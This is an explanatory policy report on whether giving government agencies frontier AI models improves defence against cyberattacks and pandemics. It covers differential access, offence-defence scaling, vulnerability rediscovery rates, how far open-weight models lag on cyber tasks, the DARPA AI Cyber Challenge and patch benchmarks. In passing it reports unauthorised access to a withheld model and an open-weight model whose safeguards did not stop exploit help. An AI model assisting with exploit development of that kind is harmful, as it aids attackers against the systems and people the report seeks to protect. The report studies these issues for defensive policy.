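# Does Giving Governments Frontier AI Improve Defence Against Cyberattacks and Pandemics?

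## The claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. By 2026 the leading ones could find security flaws in code that specialists had missed for years, and they could help biologists interpret data and plan research. The companies that build these models, several policy institutes and some governments have concluded that public agencies should get them early. They argue that agencies with these models can repair software, recognise attackers and notice outbreaks sooner. They also argue that government access lowers the chance of catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm on the scale of a pandemic or a long failure of critical infrastructure such as power and water.

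The argument became urgent in April 2026, when the US developer Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic withheld the model from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to eleven partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

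### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. It is called a zero-day while the software's maker has no fix for it. To carry out an attack, someone who knows about a vulnerability must also develop an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* treats finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits as separate skills. A hacker who knows of a weakness in how a program handles memory still has to work out which inputs will corrupt that memory precisely enough to crash the program or run the hacker's own code. An attacker needs both skills, whereas a defender can often manage with only the first, though a working exploit is good proof that a flaw is real.

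A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability, and it protects only the systems where someone installs it. Before anyone writes a patch, an engineer triages the report by checking whether the vulnerability is real, how serious it is and whether to fix it before others in the queue. People who find flaws in software they do not own normally follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report the flaw privately to the maintainers and publish it only after it is fixed or a deadline passes.

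For example, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported the flaw, the maintainers patched it, and Anthropic then described it publicly. For many flaws that were still unpatched, it published cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that doesn't reveal the text but lets the author prove later what it said when the hash was published.

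Cyber defenders also watch the attackers. They share threat intelligence, which is information about who is attacking, how and against whom, so that others can protect themselves.

Metagenomic sequencing is the closest equivalent in biology to scanning code. An ordinary diagnostic test looks for a pathogen that a doctor already suspects, whereas metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. Hospitals already use the method, and the UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list its use by the National Health Service for rapid bedside detection among the successes of the national biosecurity strategy. The equivalent of a software patch is a medical countermeasure, which is a vaccine, drug or diagnostic for use against a biological threat. Unlike a patch, which can be downloaded, a countermeasure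 has to be tested on people, manufactured and delivered.

### The claim as its proponents put it

Anthropic argues that the skill that makes a model dangerous in an attacker's hands is the same one software makers need to clean up old code and write safer new code. It describes Glasswing as a step towards giving defenders "a durable advantage", which would be a lasting shift in their favour. Six months earlier, Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) had made the weaker claim that adopting AI would be key for defenders "to keep pace" and so preserve the existing balance with attackers.

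OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shares the conclusion but disagrees about how many defenders should have the tools. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in the same month as Glasswing, rejects confining capable models to a very small number of approved partners, arguing that criminals will use whatever is available and that even mid-tier models help them. OpenAI wants to equip trusted defenders, including government defenders "at every level", faster than adversaries can adapt, with stricter vetting and monitoring as the models become more powerful. It also concedes that "access alone is not enough" and asks for channels through which agencies, companies and AI developers can share threat intelligence and agree on which systems to protect first.

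Both companies are proposing differential access, which means giving defenders earlier or fuller access to a capable model than other users get. Its value depends on the lead time, the period between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equal one. Nobody in this debate expects the lead time to be long. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that most assessments hold that China either has models of this kind already or will have them in slightly less than a year. *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, from The Paypers, describes a joint statement on cryptography of 2 December 2026 in which the three US government bodies took a similar view. They expect the capabilities to reach cybercriminals and hostile states, and want infrastructure hardened before that happens.

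For biology, OpenAI uses the phrase "defensive acceleration". *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* defines the company's aim as making sure that frontier AI will "meaningfully advantage the people building society's defenses". The programme sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, for vetted developers of biodefence tools, and opens it to selected US and allied government teams with public-health or biodefence missions. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published a month later, OpenAI says it hopes these users will provide earlier warning, with help from metagenomic sequencing, and develop countermeasures and diagnostics faster. The plan acknowledges that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing, clinics and public trust as well as on models.

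The British government is acting on the same hope by founding an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of its own money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as computing and model credits. The government expects the lab to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to its announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer published as *Great Britain: Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*.

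Policy institutes tend to attach more conditions than the developers do. CSIS states that AI "will not automatically bolster defenders". It argues that models that find flaws help when agencies combine them with trusted access, rapid prioritisation and an effective repair process, and that if defenders keep working at human speed, attackers will exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them. It also acknowledges that the best results so far come from controlled or pilot settings. Kertai and Castro (2026), in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, want joint testing environments, shared threat intelligence and a one-time $500 million federal programme of matching credits to pay for finding and mitigating flaws in critical or widely used systems. On the biological side, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*,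 group AI with functional data and response infrastructure as means of making a country resilient, and devote separate chapters to detection, attribution and response.

### The agencies

In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks and helps infrastructure operators defend theirs. It had Mythos Preview by June 2026, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) both collects signals intelligence, by intercepting foreign communications and breaking into foreign systems, and protects the networks that carry the government's military and intelligence secrets.

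Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the defensive arm of GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency, and advises both government and the public. The AI Security Institute tests AI models. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced a new team on criminal misuse. The institute has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, and in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* it found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The Decoder reported that the two bodies have also published joint advice on how defenders can prepare for frontier AI and use it themselves.

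Other institutions handle disease. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the UK Health Security Agency watch for outbreaks and advise on the response. The UK government is also investing £1 billion in laboratories and other facilities under its *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*, which is meant to strengthen the country against deliberate, accidental and natural incidents. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccine research, aims to have vaccines against a new threat within 100 days.

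### Five links

Between an agency's login and a catastrophe that does not happen lie several steps, and the claim needs all of them.

| Link | In cyber defence | In biology |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An agency gets a frontier model and may run it on the systems and data that matter | A public-health body or laboratory gets one and may run it on samples and clinical data |
| Discovery | The agency finds flaws or intrusions that it would have missed | The body notices an outbreak, or identifies a promising countermeasure, that it would have missed or reached later |
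| Response | Someone writes the patch, and the owners of the systems install it in time | Officials, laboratories and manufacturers act in time |
| Attacker success | Attackers break in less often | Fewer releases of a pathogen grow into large outbreaks |
| Catastrophe | Prolonged failure of infrastructure becomes less likely, and not only ordinary crime | A deliberate pandemic becomes less likely |

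A government can use a frontier model to find many more software flaws without improving its protection. Suppose a national water regulator runs a model on the software that controls pumping stations. Its analysts found five serious flaws the year before, and with the model they find a hundred in a week. But the vendor's two engineers on the product can write only five patches a year, and the utilities install patches only when they stop the pumps for annual maintenance. After twelve months, the utilities have fixed five flaws, as many as they would have fixed without the model. If attackers get an equal model in the eighth month, they can find the other ninety-five. The regulator's longer list then helps only if the utilities use it in another way, such as disconnecting the most exposed pumps from the internet.

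Defensive uplift is the improvement in a defender's results from using a model, compared with the same defender without it. In the water example, the uplift is twentyfold if one counts flaws found and zero if one counts flaws closed. Much of the disagreement over AI in cyber defence arises because some people mean the first measure and others mean the second. A fair comparison also excludes from the uplift any flaw that the agency's older tools would have caught in the same week.

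It is just as important to compare later steps in the chain with what would have happened without the defenders' models. Attackers are getting better models too, so break-ins could increase even if the claim is true, as long as they would otherwise have increased more. A raw count of attacks is therefore weak evidence by itself. Patching a system also doesn't stop an attacker who has bought an employee's password.

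Some cases show most of the steps between government access to AI and better defence. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that CERT Polska, Poland's national computer-emergency team, used the company's models to help identify six vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS, the software on a widely used make of router. Human researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they prevented attacks it had already observed. However, the account comes from the company that sells the models, and it gives no figure for how many router owners installed the fixes and no estimate of what the team would have found without AI.

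The last link is the hardest to support, and proponents often argue for it with figures that are evidence for the previous link. Kertai and Castro justify their $500 million with the tens of billions of dollars that cyberattacks cost the United States each year. Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year. Losses of that size are a good reason to spend money on defence, but they come from many separate crimes, and a fall in ransomware would not show that a state-backed team could no longer black out a region. Such teams are few and patient, and can often find zero-days of their own. Events on that scale are also so rare that years without one are weak evidence that defences have improved.

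The link is more complicated in biology because OpenAI counts natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as biological threats alongside deliberate attacks. A system that detects a natural outbreak a week earlier may save many lives without reducing the risk of misuse, although it would presumably detect a deliberate release as well. Earlier detection mostly reduces the harm from an attack that has already begun. It makes an attack less likely only indirectly, through the deterrence that the title *Deterrence by Resilience* suggests, because an attacker who expects a country to contain the disease has less reason to release it.

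### Narrow use and broad deployment

"Giving governments frontier AI" can mean two different policies. The first is narrow defensive use, which limits access to a named protective task, agency and set of data, such as letting CISA scan civilian government code. OpenAI's government access for biology comes close to this on paper, since the company confines it to "bounded mission work" by authorised users, with expert review of the scientific output. The second is broad national-security deployment, which makes a model generally available across military and intelligence agencies for both offensive and defensive work.

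A single developer can pursue both policies at once. R&D World's report on the biodefence programme also mentions OpenAI's $200 million pilot with the US Defense Department and its deployments at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories. Knowing which agency has access doesn't settle which policy is being followed, because the NSA has both a defensive mission and an intelligence one. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, a senior NSA official wants access to "all" AI models, while the agency is taking a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing them. Testing a model falls well short of deploying it for espionage, but outsiders would find it hard to tell where testing stopped and espionage began.

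The difference matters because broad deployment also adds to the power of the state. A model that finds software flaws to repair can also find flaws to break in through, and a model that sorts threat reports can also sort intercepted messages or records of a government's own citizens. The state gains these abilities even if no hospital or water company becomes safer. Defence and spying can also conflict at the response link, because a flaw in common software is useful to a spy agency only until someone patches it.

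A serious counterargument is that intelligence agencies see attackers preparing, sometimes from inside the attackers' own networks, and can warn the targets. If better models make those warnings earlier, some of the protective benefit depends on agencies that also conduct offensive work. Some proponents go further. In a single paragraph, Anthropic moves from securing critical infrastructure to the need for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". The need for such a lead is a claim about the balance of power between states, and evidence that a civilian agency patched its software faster cannot establish it.

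## What theory predicts about attackers and defenders with the same tool

A maintainer and an attacker can use the same frontier model to find the same flaw in a program. Likewise, a network's owner can use a system that breaks into computer networks automatically to find weaknesses to repair, while an intruder can use it to find a way in. A government's gain from such a tool therefore depends on when attackers get an equal one and how they use it.

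The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts by the US scientific academies, predicts that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the near term. One reason is that an attacker has to exploit only one flaw to get into a target, while defenders have to secure every asset and entry point. Another is that AI speeds up attackers' work more, because they can automate scouting a network, finding flaws and deceiving staff. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking the systems they protect, which is harder to speed up. The experts think defenders could gain the advantage later with sustained investment and coordination.

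Defenders have some advantages because they can change the code and can usually read it, whereas outsiders often cannot see it. But reading the code may matter less than it did. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in tests by the security vendor XBOW, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better without a web application's source code than the older GPT-5 did with it.

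### More effort on both sides

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Scholars of war have often expressed it as a fixed ratio. For example, an attacker might need to spend three dollars for every dollar the defender spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, objected that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. If a country can afford a wall along only half its border, an invader can go around it. Doubling the budget would complete the wall and so much more than double the protection.

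They built a small mathematical model of the search for zero-days. Let N be the number of flaws in the defenders' software, A the attacker's effort and D the defenders' effort, with one unit of effort finding one flaw on average. The attacker acquires a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defenders have not found. The expected number of zero-days is

**min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N**

The part before the multiplication sign is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N. The fraction is the share of all flaws that the defenders still do not know about. For software with 100 flaws and two sides that search equally hard, the formula gives these results:

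| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker holds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so extra effort on both sides leaves the attacker with more zero-days. Once defenders have found half of the flaws, further effort on both sides leaves the attacker with fewer zero-days, because defenders already know about more of the flaws the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive. The number of zero-days peaks at the same point even if the attacker works half or twice as hard as the defenders.

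Some kinds of conflict never reach the defensive half of the curve. When a warship fires interceptors at incoming missiles, each interceptor has some chance of missing. If both sides double the number they fire, twice as many missiles get through. The defence could avoid this only by filling the air around the ship with interceptors, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt is possible because the interceptors would get in one another's way. In their cyber model, defence eventually wins because defenders can in principle find every flaw, and a flaw is useless to the attacker once defenders have found it.

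In the model, better search tools have the same effect as everyone searching harder, so progress in AI should help attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-run effect uncertain, because the formula assumes that the two searches are independent, while two sides with similar tools may find similar flaws. If both sides searched equally hard and found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would have no zero-days, however hard they searched. In the long run, Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defence to gain a decisive advantage if tools ever let defenders find a large majority of their flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

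The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search and that each unit of effort finds as many as the last. In the paper, the basic pattern survived when several of the assumptions were relaxed. For a government, the more doubtful assumption is that finding a flaw is as good as fixing it. Suppose both sides find 80 of the 100 flaws. Under the formula, the attacker has 16 zero-days. But if the defenders have fixed only 10 of the flaws they found, an attacker who searches independently has about 72 usable flaws.

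### Whether defenders can use up the flaws

Reaching the defensive half of the curve depends on how much effort goes into finding flaws relative to how many there are. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that finding and fixing flaws did little good over the long term. He reasoned that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender, so fixing it barely reduces the number of flaws the attacker can use. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports his conclusion when search effort is low, but not when it is high.

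Researchers have tried to settle the matter by measuring how often two parties independently find the same flaw, which is called rediscovery. Two teams published rediscovery rates in 2017.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied a private collection of zero-days. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the chance of someone else finding and publishing a given flaw was 5.7% within a year and below 1% within the first ninety days. The average exploit in the collection lasted 6.9 years. The data set was small and may not be typical. It also shows how often secret flaws became public, not how often another attacker found them and stayed silent, which is what a government worried about attackers wants to know.

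*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports in the records of four software projects. Of 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, 340 (12.7%) had reports from at least two independent parties. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for the Android operating system and 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL. The OpenSSL records were short and incomplete. For example, they list one finder for the Heartbleed flaw, though two teams had found it within days of each other.

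These are the corrected figures. When the study first appeared, The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* put the rate for Android, Chrome and Firefox at 15% to 20% within a year. The team later removed duplicates that came from the same person or from Google's automatic testing system alone.

The Harvard count probably underestimates what attackers find. People stop reporting a flaw once there is a patch for it, so the count covers only the weeks or months before then, while criminals can keep looking. But people who report flaws to Google or Mozilla may search differently from spies. The only comparison with a spy agency's own collection covers just five serious vulnerabilities, from NSA hacking tools leaked by a group known as the Shadow Brokers. Someone else had found and used one of the five before the leak. Herr and colleagues mention the resulting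 20% but advise scepticism, since nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock had leaked.

If a government fixed 1,000 flaws, the 2017 rates imply that someone else would also have found about 57 of them within a year, on RAND's measure, or about 127 before the patch, on Harvard's. Fixing the rest would not have deprived attackers of any flaws over that period, though it might matter later. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of recorded rediscoveries came within a month of the original report, so a slow repair loses much of its value.

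A low rediscovery rate does not prove that flaws are too numerous to exhaust, because flaws could be few but so hard to find that two searchers rarely find the same one. In a simulation that Herr and colleagues describe, the rate was 9% for immature software and below 1% for mature, hardened code, which presumably has fewer flaws left. Herr and Ablon (2017) also stressed, in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, that the rate depends heavily on the length of the period studied.

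The rate also isn't fixed. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the chance that an attacker also finds a given flaw is the share of all flaws that the attacker finds, A divided by N, so it rises as attackers search harder. Taken at face value, a rate of 12.7% puts both sides far to the left in the table. If each then doubled its effort, the attacker's zero-days would rise from about 11 to 19 per hundred flaws. The real rates pool many searchers of unequal skill, so this calculation shows only the direction of the change.

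More recent evidence also suggests that large programs still hold many flaws. The flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD had survived 27 years of review. In an experiment by Anthropic that Johnson describes, AI agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, while a coordinated group found 266 with about four times as much computation. The smaller search had left most of the flaws unfound. A government with the same model as a criminal gang could therefore miss most of what the gang finds if it runs the model less effectively.

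Some evidence supports the more hopeful idea that similar tools find similar flaws. Anthropic observed that its agents often did the same thing where people would have varied. But that finding was about how agents behave together, and only a direct comparison of the flaws found by two separate searches would show how far they overlap. For large and changing software, defenders are probably still in the half of the curve where equal progress helps attackers. They are more likely to find all the flaws in a small program that rarely changes, such as the software in a pump controller.

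### Giving defenders a head start

Differential access can avoid the unfavourable half of the curve because it raises the defenders' effort without raising the attacker's. In the earlier example of software with 100 flaws, the attacker holds 16 zero-days if each side finds 20 flaws. If only the defenders get a better tool and find 80, the attacker's total falls to 4. It returns to 16 if the attacker later gets the tool too. If only the attacker had the tool, the total would be 64.

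The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, turned this idea into a framework for developers in 2025. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* distinguishes three approaches according to how dangerous a model's cyber skills are:

- **Promote Access** is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer opens the model to everyone and encourages defenders to adopt it, for example through early-access programmes or financial help.
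- **Manage Access** is for medium-risk capabilities. The developer vets users and gives them different levels of access, so that a maker of operating systems might get the full model and a small security firm a more limited version.
- **Deny by Default** is for the highest-risk capabilities, such as those that would let a criminal group work at the level of a state. Only a few selected defenders get the model, under close monitoring.

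Project Glasswing looks most like Deny by Default, and OpenAI's tiers of vetted defenders look like Manage Access. IAPS wants some defenders to have the model under all three approaches, because attackers can get similar skills in other ways. They can use an open model slightly behind the frontier, steal an advanced one or, if they are a state, build their own. If a developer withholds a model from everybody, defenders will be unprepared for attackers with those skills. The framework's term for this danger is an "offensive overhang".

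Developers choose the defenders by asking how securely an organisation could use the model and how much damage an attack on that organisation would cause. The two criteria can conflict. Water companies, schools and hospitals are attractive targets, but many lack the staff to run an advanced model or protect it from theft. The framework therefore favours defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security companies. In one of its example schemes, a government or other operator keeps a very capable system to itself and uses it to test other organisations' defences as a service. A hospital would then benefit without handling the model, and the agency running the tests would not need to share it with the rest of the government.

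Giving more defenders early access to the tool gets more repairs started. It also raises the chance that their head start ends early, because each additional user has an account that an attacker could steal.

### How much a head start is worth

A simple formula shows what defenders have to do before the lead time runs out:

**share of findable flaws closed when attackers catch up = share found × share patched and installed within the lead time**

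Findable flaws are those that an attacker with an equal model could find. The share patched and installed is the fraction of flaws found by defenders for which a patch has been written and installed. The figures that follow are illustrative. Readers can look for measured rates in disclosure records.

If defenders find 80% of the findable flaws and install patches for 14% of those before attackers arrive, they close about 11% of the findable flaws (0.80 × 0.14) and leave 89% open. If they install patches for 90% of the flaws they find, they close 72% and leave 28% open.

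In the slow case, a better model helps the defenders little. Even if it found every flaw, the share of flaws closed would rise only from 11% to 14%. If the defenders kept their current model but doubled the share of found flaws they patch to 28%, they would close 22% of all flaws.

The formula treats all flaws as equal, so it understates the benefit of good triage. If engineers repair the most dangerous flaws first, fixing 11% of the flaws could remove much more than 11% of the danger. The formula also leaves out defences other than patching, such as taking an exposed system off the internet. But an attacker needs only one way in, so a bank that closes 72% of the flaws in its systems becomes harder to attack, but not 72% safer.

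### How long the lead time is

The best measurement of the lead time comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which compared closed models with open-weight ones in July 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot monitor or recall the copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months. In AISI's tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

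The shorter figure comes from 70 tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to an expert. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. On one with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older. AISI regards the simulations as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them, and they had no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

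These lags are measured from one model's release to another's. Counting from April 2026, when Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview, a lag of four to seven months would end between August and November, and a ten-month lag would end in February 2027. But the frontier does not advance evenly, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that April.

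The institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, next tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights were due at the end of July. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks. This was somewhat reassuring for defenders, because the leading open-weight model had still not caught up more than three months after Glasswing began. However, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits.

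An attacker may not need a model equal to the best one. Johnson reports XBOW's finding that cheaper models, including GLM-5.2, can now complete moderately complex hacking tasks that models of their class failed six months earlier. Because each attempt costs less, a user can make many more, and this sometimes lets a cheap model outperform an expensive one. In AISI's simulations, one run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although repetition will not help with a step that the model cannot do at all. The lead time therefore differs by task, and for finding simple flaws in websites it may already be over.

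Theft can end the lead time even sooner. In April 2026, the month Mythos Preview was introduced, news reports described unauthorised access to it. The lead time over the people involved was a few weeks at most, whether or not they meant harm. A developer can shut out an intruder who reaches a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall a stolen copy.

The National Academies consultation concludes that controlled access, export controls on AI hardware and limits on distribution may buy time but are "unlikely to be durable", because the technology spreads quickly around the world. This is expert judgement, not a measurement, but the narrowing gap in the British tests is consistent with it.

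Four to ten months is a reasonable planning range for the spread of a frontier capability to ordinary criminals. A hostile state could get it sooner, either by theft or because its own developers already have a similar model. According to some of the assessments that CSIS collected, China's developers already do. Only records of real attacks can show whether and how attackers use the capability once they have it.

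The next table applies the formula to this range and shows illustrative shares of findable flaws closed. It assumes that defenders find 80% of the findable flaws at the start and repair them at a steady pace. The slow pace is the earlier example's 14% spread over seven months, and the fast pace is the 90%.

| Pace of repair | Lead time of 4 months | 7 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6% | 11% | 16% |
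| Fast | 41% | 72% | 80% |

Another six months of lead time adds about ten percentage points for the slow defenders and about forty for the fast ones. Restricting a model for longer therefore helps most where governments and software makers already make repairs quickly.

### Why biology is different

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work. Their cyber model favours defence in the long run, but the reasons for this are much weaker for pathogens. An attacker can't use a software flaw against systems that have been patched. Identifying a pathogen doesn't make people any less susceptible to it, and protecting them takes longer than distributing a software patch.

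Defenders also cannot work through every possible pathogen as they can a program's code, because the list of pathogens is not finite. A detailed catalogue of the most dangerous candidates could also help an attacker. Measures that work against many pathogens at once, such as metagenomic sequencing, come closest to the saturation that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe.

OpenAI's remark that "biology is physical" applies to attackers as well as defenders, since someone with an excellent model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon. When attackers get an equal model therefore matters less in biology than in software. The British lag of four to seven months can't be used to estimate that date for biology, because it comes from cyber results, which AISI says support no inference about other capabilities.

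In biology, defenders face a second time limit once a pathogen begins to spread. Earlier detection gives officials more time to respond, but they can use it only if laboratories, factories and clinics are ready. Governments have to build those before an outbreak, and some take years to build, far longer than any lead in AI models is likely to last.

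## What controlled tests show about AI in cyber defence

In a controlled test, the organisers either know the right answer in advance or compare people who have a tool with people who don't. Such tests can estimate what share of flaws AI systems find and what share they patch correctly. They can also measure how well AI helps security staff recognise an attack.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether machines could find and repair software flaws without human help. Of 42 teams, seven reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours, each with a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. In *SoK* (2026), Zhang, Park and other competitors and organisers reconstructed the contest from its database and the systems' code.

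The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They modelled most of the flaws on old ones but wrote them from scratch, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. A system had to search a whole program in 16 of the 48 scored challenges, and check a particular change to the code in the other 32. Eight challenges contained no planted flaw.

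A system proved it had found a flaw by submitting an input that made the program crash or misbehave. A patch had to prevent that fault without breaking the program's normal functions. Patches earned up to six points and proofs up to two. Late submissions earned less, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%. The article describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but it is a share of all 63, and the systems patched 80% of the flaws they found. Some accounts still give 77% and 61% because DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws.

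The totals pool all seven systems, so a flaw counts if any one of them found it. An agency running a single system would have found fewer.

The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and wrote 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

DARPA gives the cost as about $152 per competition task. Programme manager Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* show that this is the cost of one success of any kind, whether a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle linking them. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That is cheap for repairing a flaw in important software, even though it leaves out the engineers' time.

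Part of this success did not require AI. Fuzzing, an older method, feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it crash. When Zhang and colleagues ran fuzzing alone on the same programs, it found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, and Zhang and colleagues give language models most of the credit. The gain over the older tool was therefore closer to 22 flaws than to 54. Of those 22, 15 were in challenges that specified which code change to examine, so the AI helped most in checking new code.

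The contest also included a small triage test, in which the organisers sent out 13 bug reports, five of them false. The two systems that gave a verdict on nearly every report judged 10 and 9 correctly, which is better than guessing but too unreliable for a maintainer to act on without checking.

Reliability explained much of the ranking. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running. Two strong rivals began to do worse partway through, probably because their systems could not handle one large program that needed about a terabyte of disk space. DARPA promised to release all of the systems as open source, but a government that downloads one still needs engineers who can keep it working.

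The results of the AIxCC final are now dated, because the teams relied on models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which are far weaker at this work than Mythos Preview. In June 2026 the security company RunSybil published a post titled *Reproducing top results from the AIxCC with general access AI models and $600*, which is cited in a different survey also called *SoK* (2026), short for "systematisation of knowledge". If the claim in the title holds, small agencies and small criminal groups can now afford tools that once took a team two years to build.

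Newer work has moved from planted flaws to real ones. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found 83 vulnerabilities in a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026. According to *Drishti* (2026), OpenAI's Patch the Planet began in June 2026 with 19 major open-source projects and has identified hundreds of security issues. Security engineers review every finding before it goes to the maintainers. Nobody knows how many flaws the software in either effort contained, so neither gives a detection rate that can be compared with DARPA's 86%.

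### How a patch can pass and still be wrong

An automatic test usually scores a patch by rerunning the original exploit to see whether it still works, then running the program's existing tests to see whether anything else has broken. A patch can pass both checks and still be wrong, because the exploit is only one way of reaching the flaw and the existing tests cover only some of what the program does.

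Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give an example from the programming language PHP, whose range() function makes a list of values between two end points. If one end point was a number and the other an empty list, the function treated both as text and crashed. PHP's developers corrected the faulty check. A cruder patch would wait until the point where the crash occurred and reject any pair that was not all text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's old tests, but the cruder one also rejects a number paired with a numeral stored as text, such as 9.9 and '0', which PHP is meant to accept. A website that relied on such a pair would break after the update.

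Le and colleagues therefore added a further check. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects and, for each, took the test that the project's own developers had written to accompany their fix. Three Anthropic models then tried to patch the bugs:

| Model | Patches that stop the exploit | Patches that pass the developers' test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
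| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the exploit failed the developers' test. Performance is improving, and models stronger than Opus 4.7 probably do better, but scoring patches only on whether they stop the exploit makes the problem look almost solved when it isn't.

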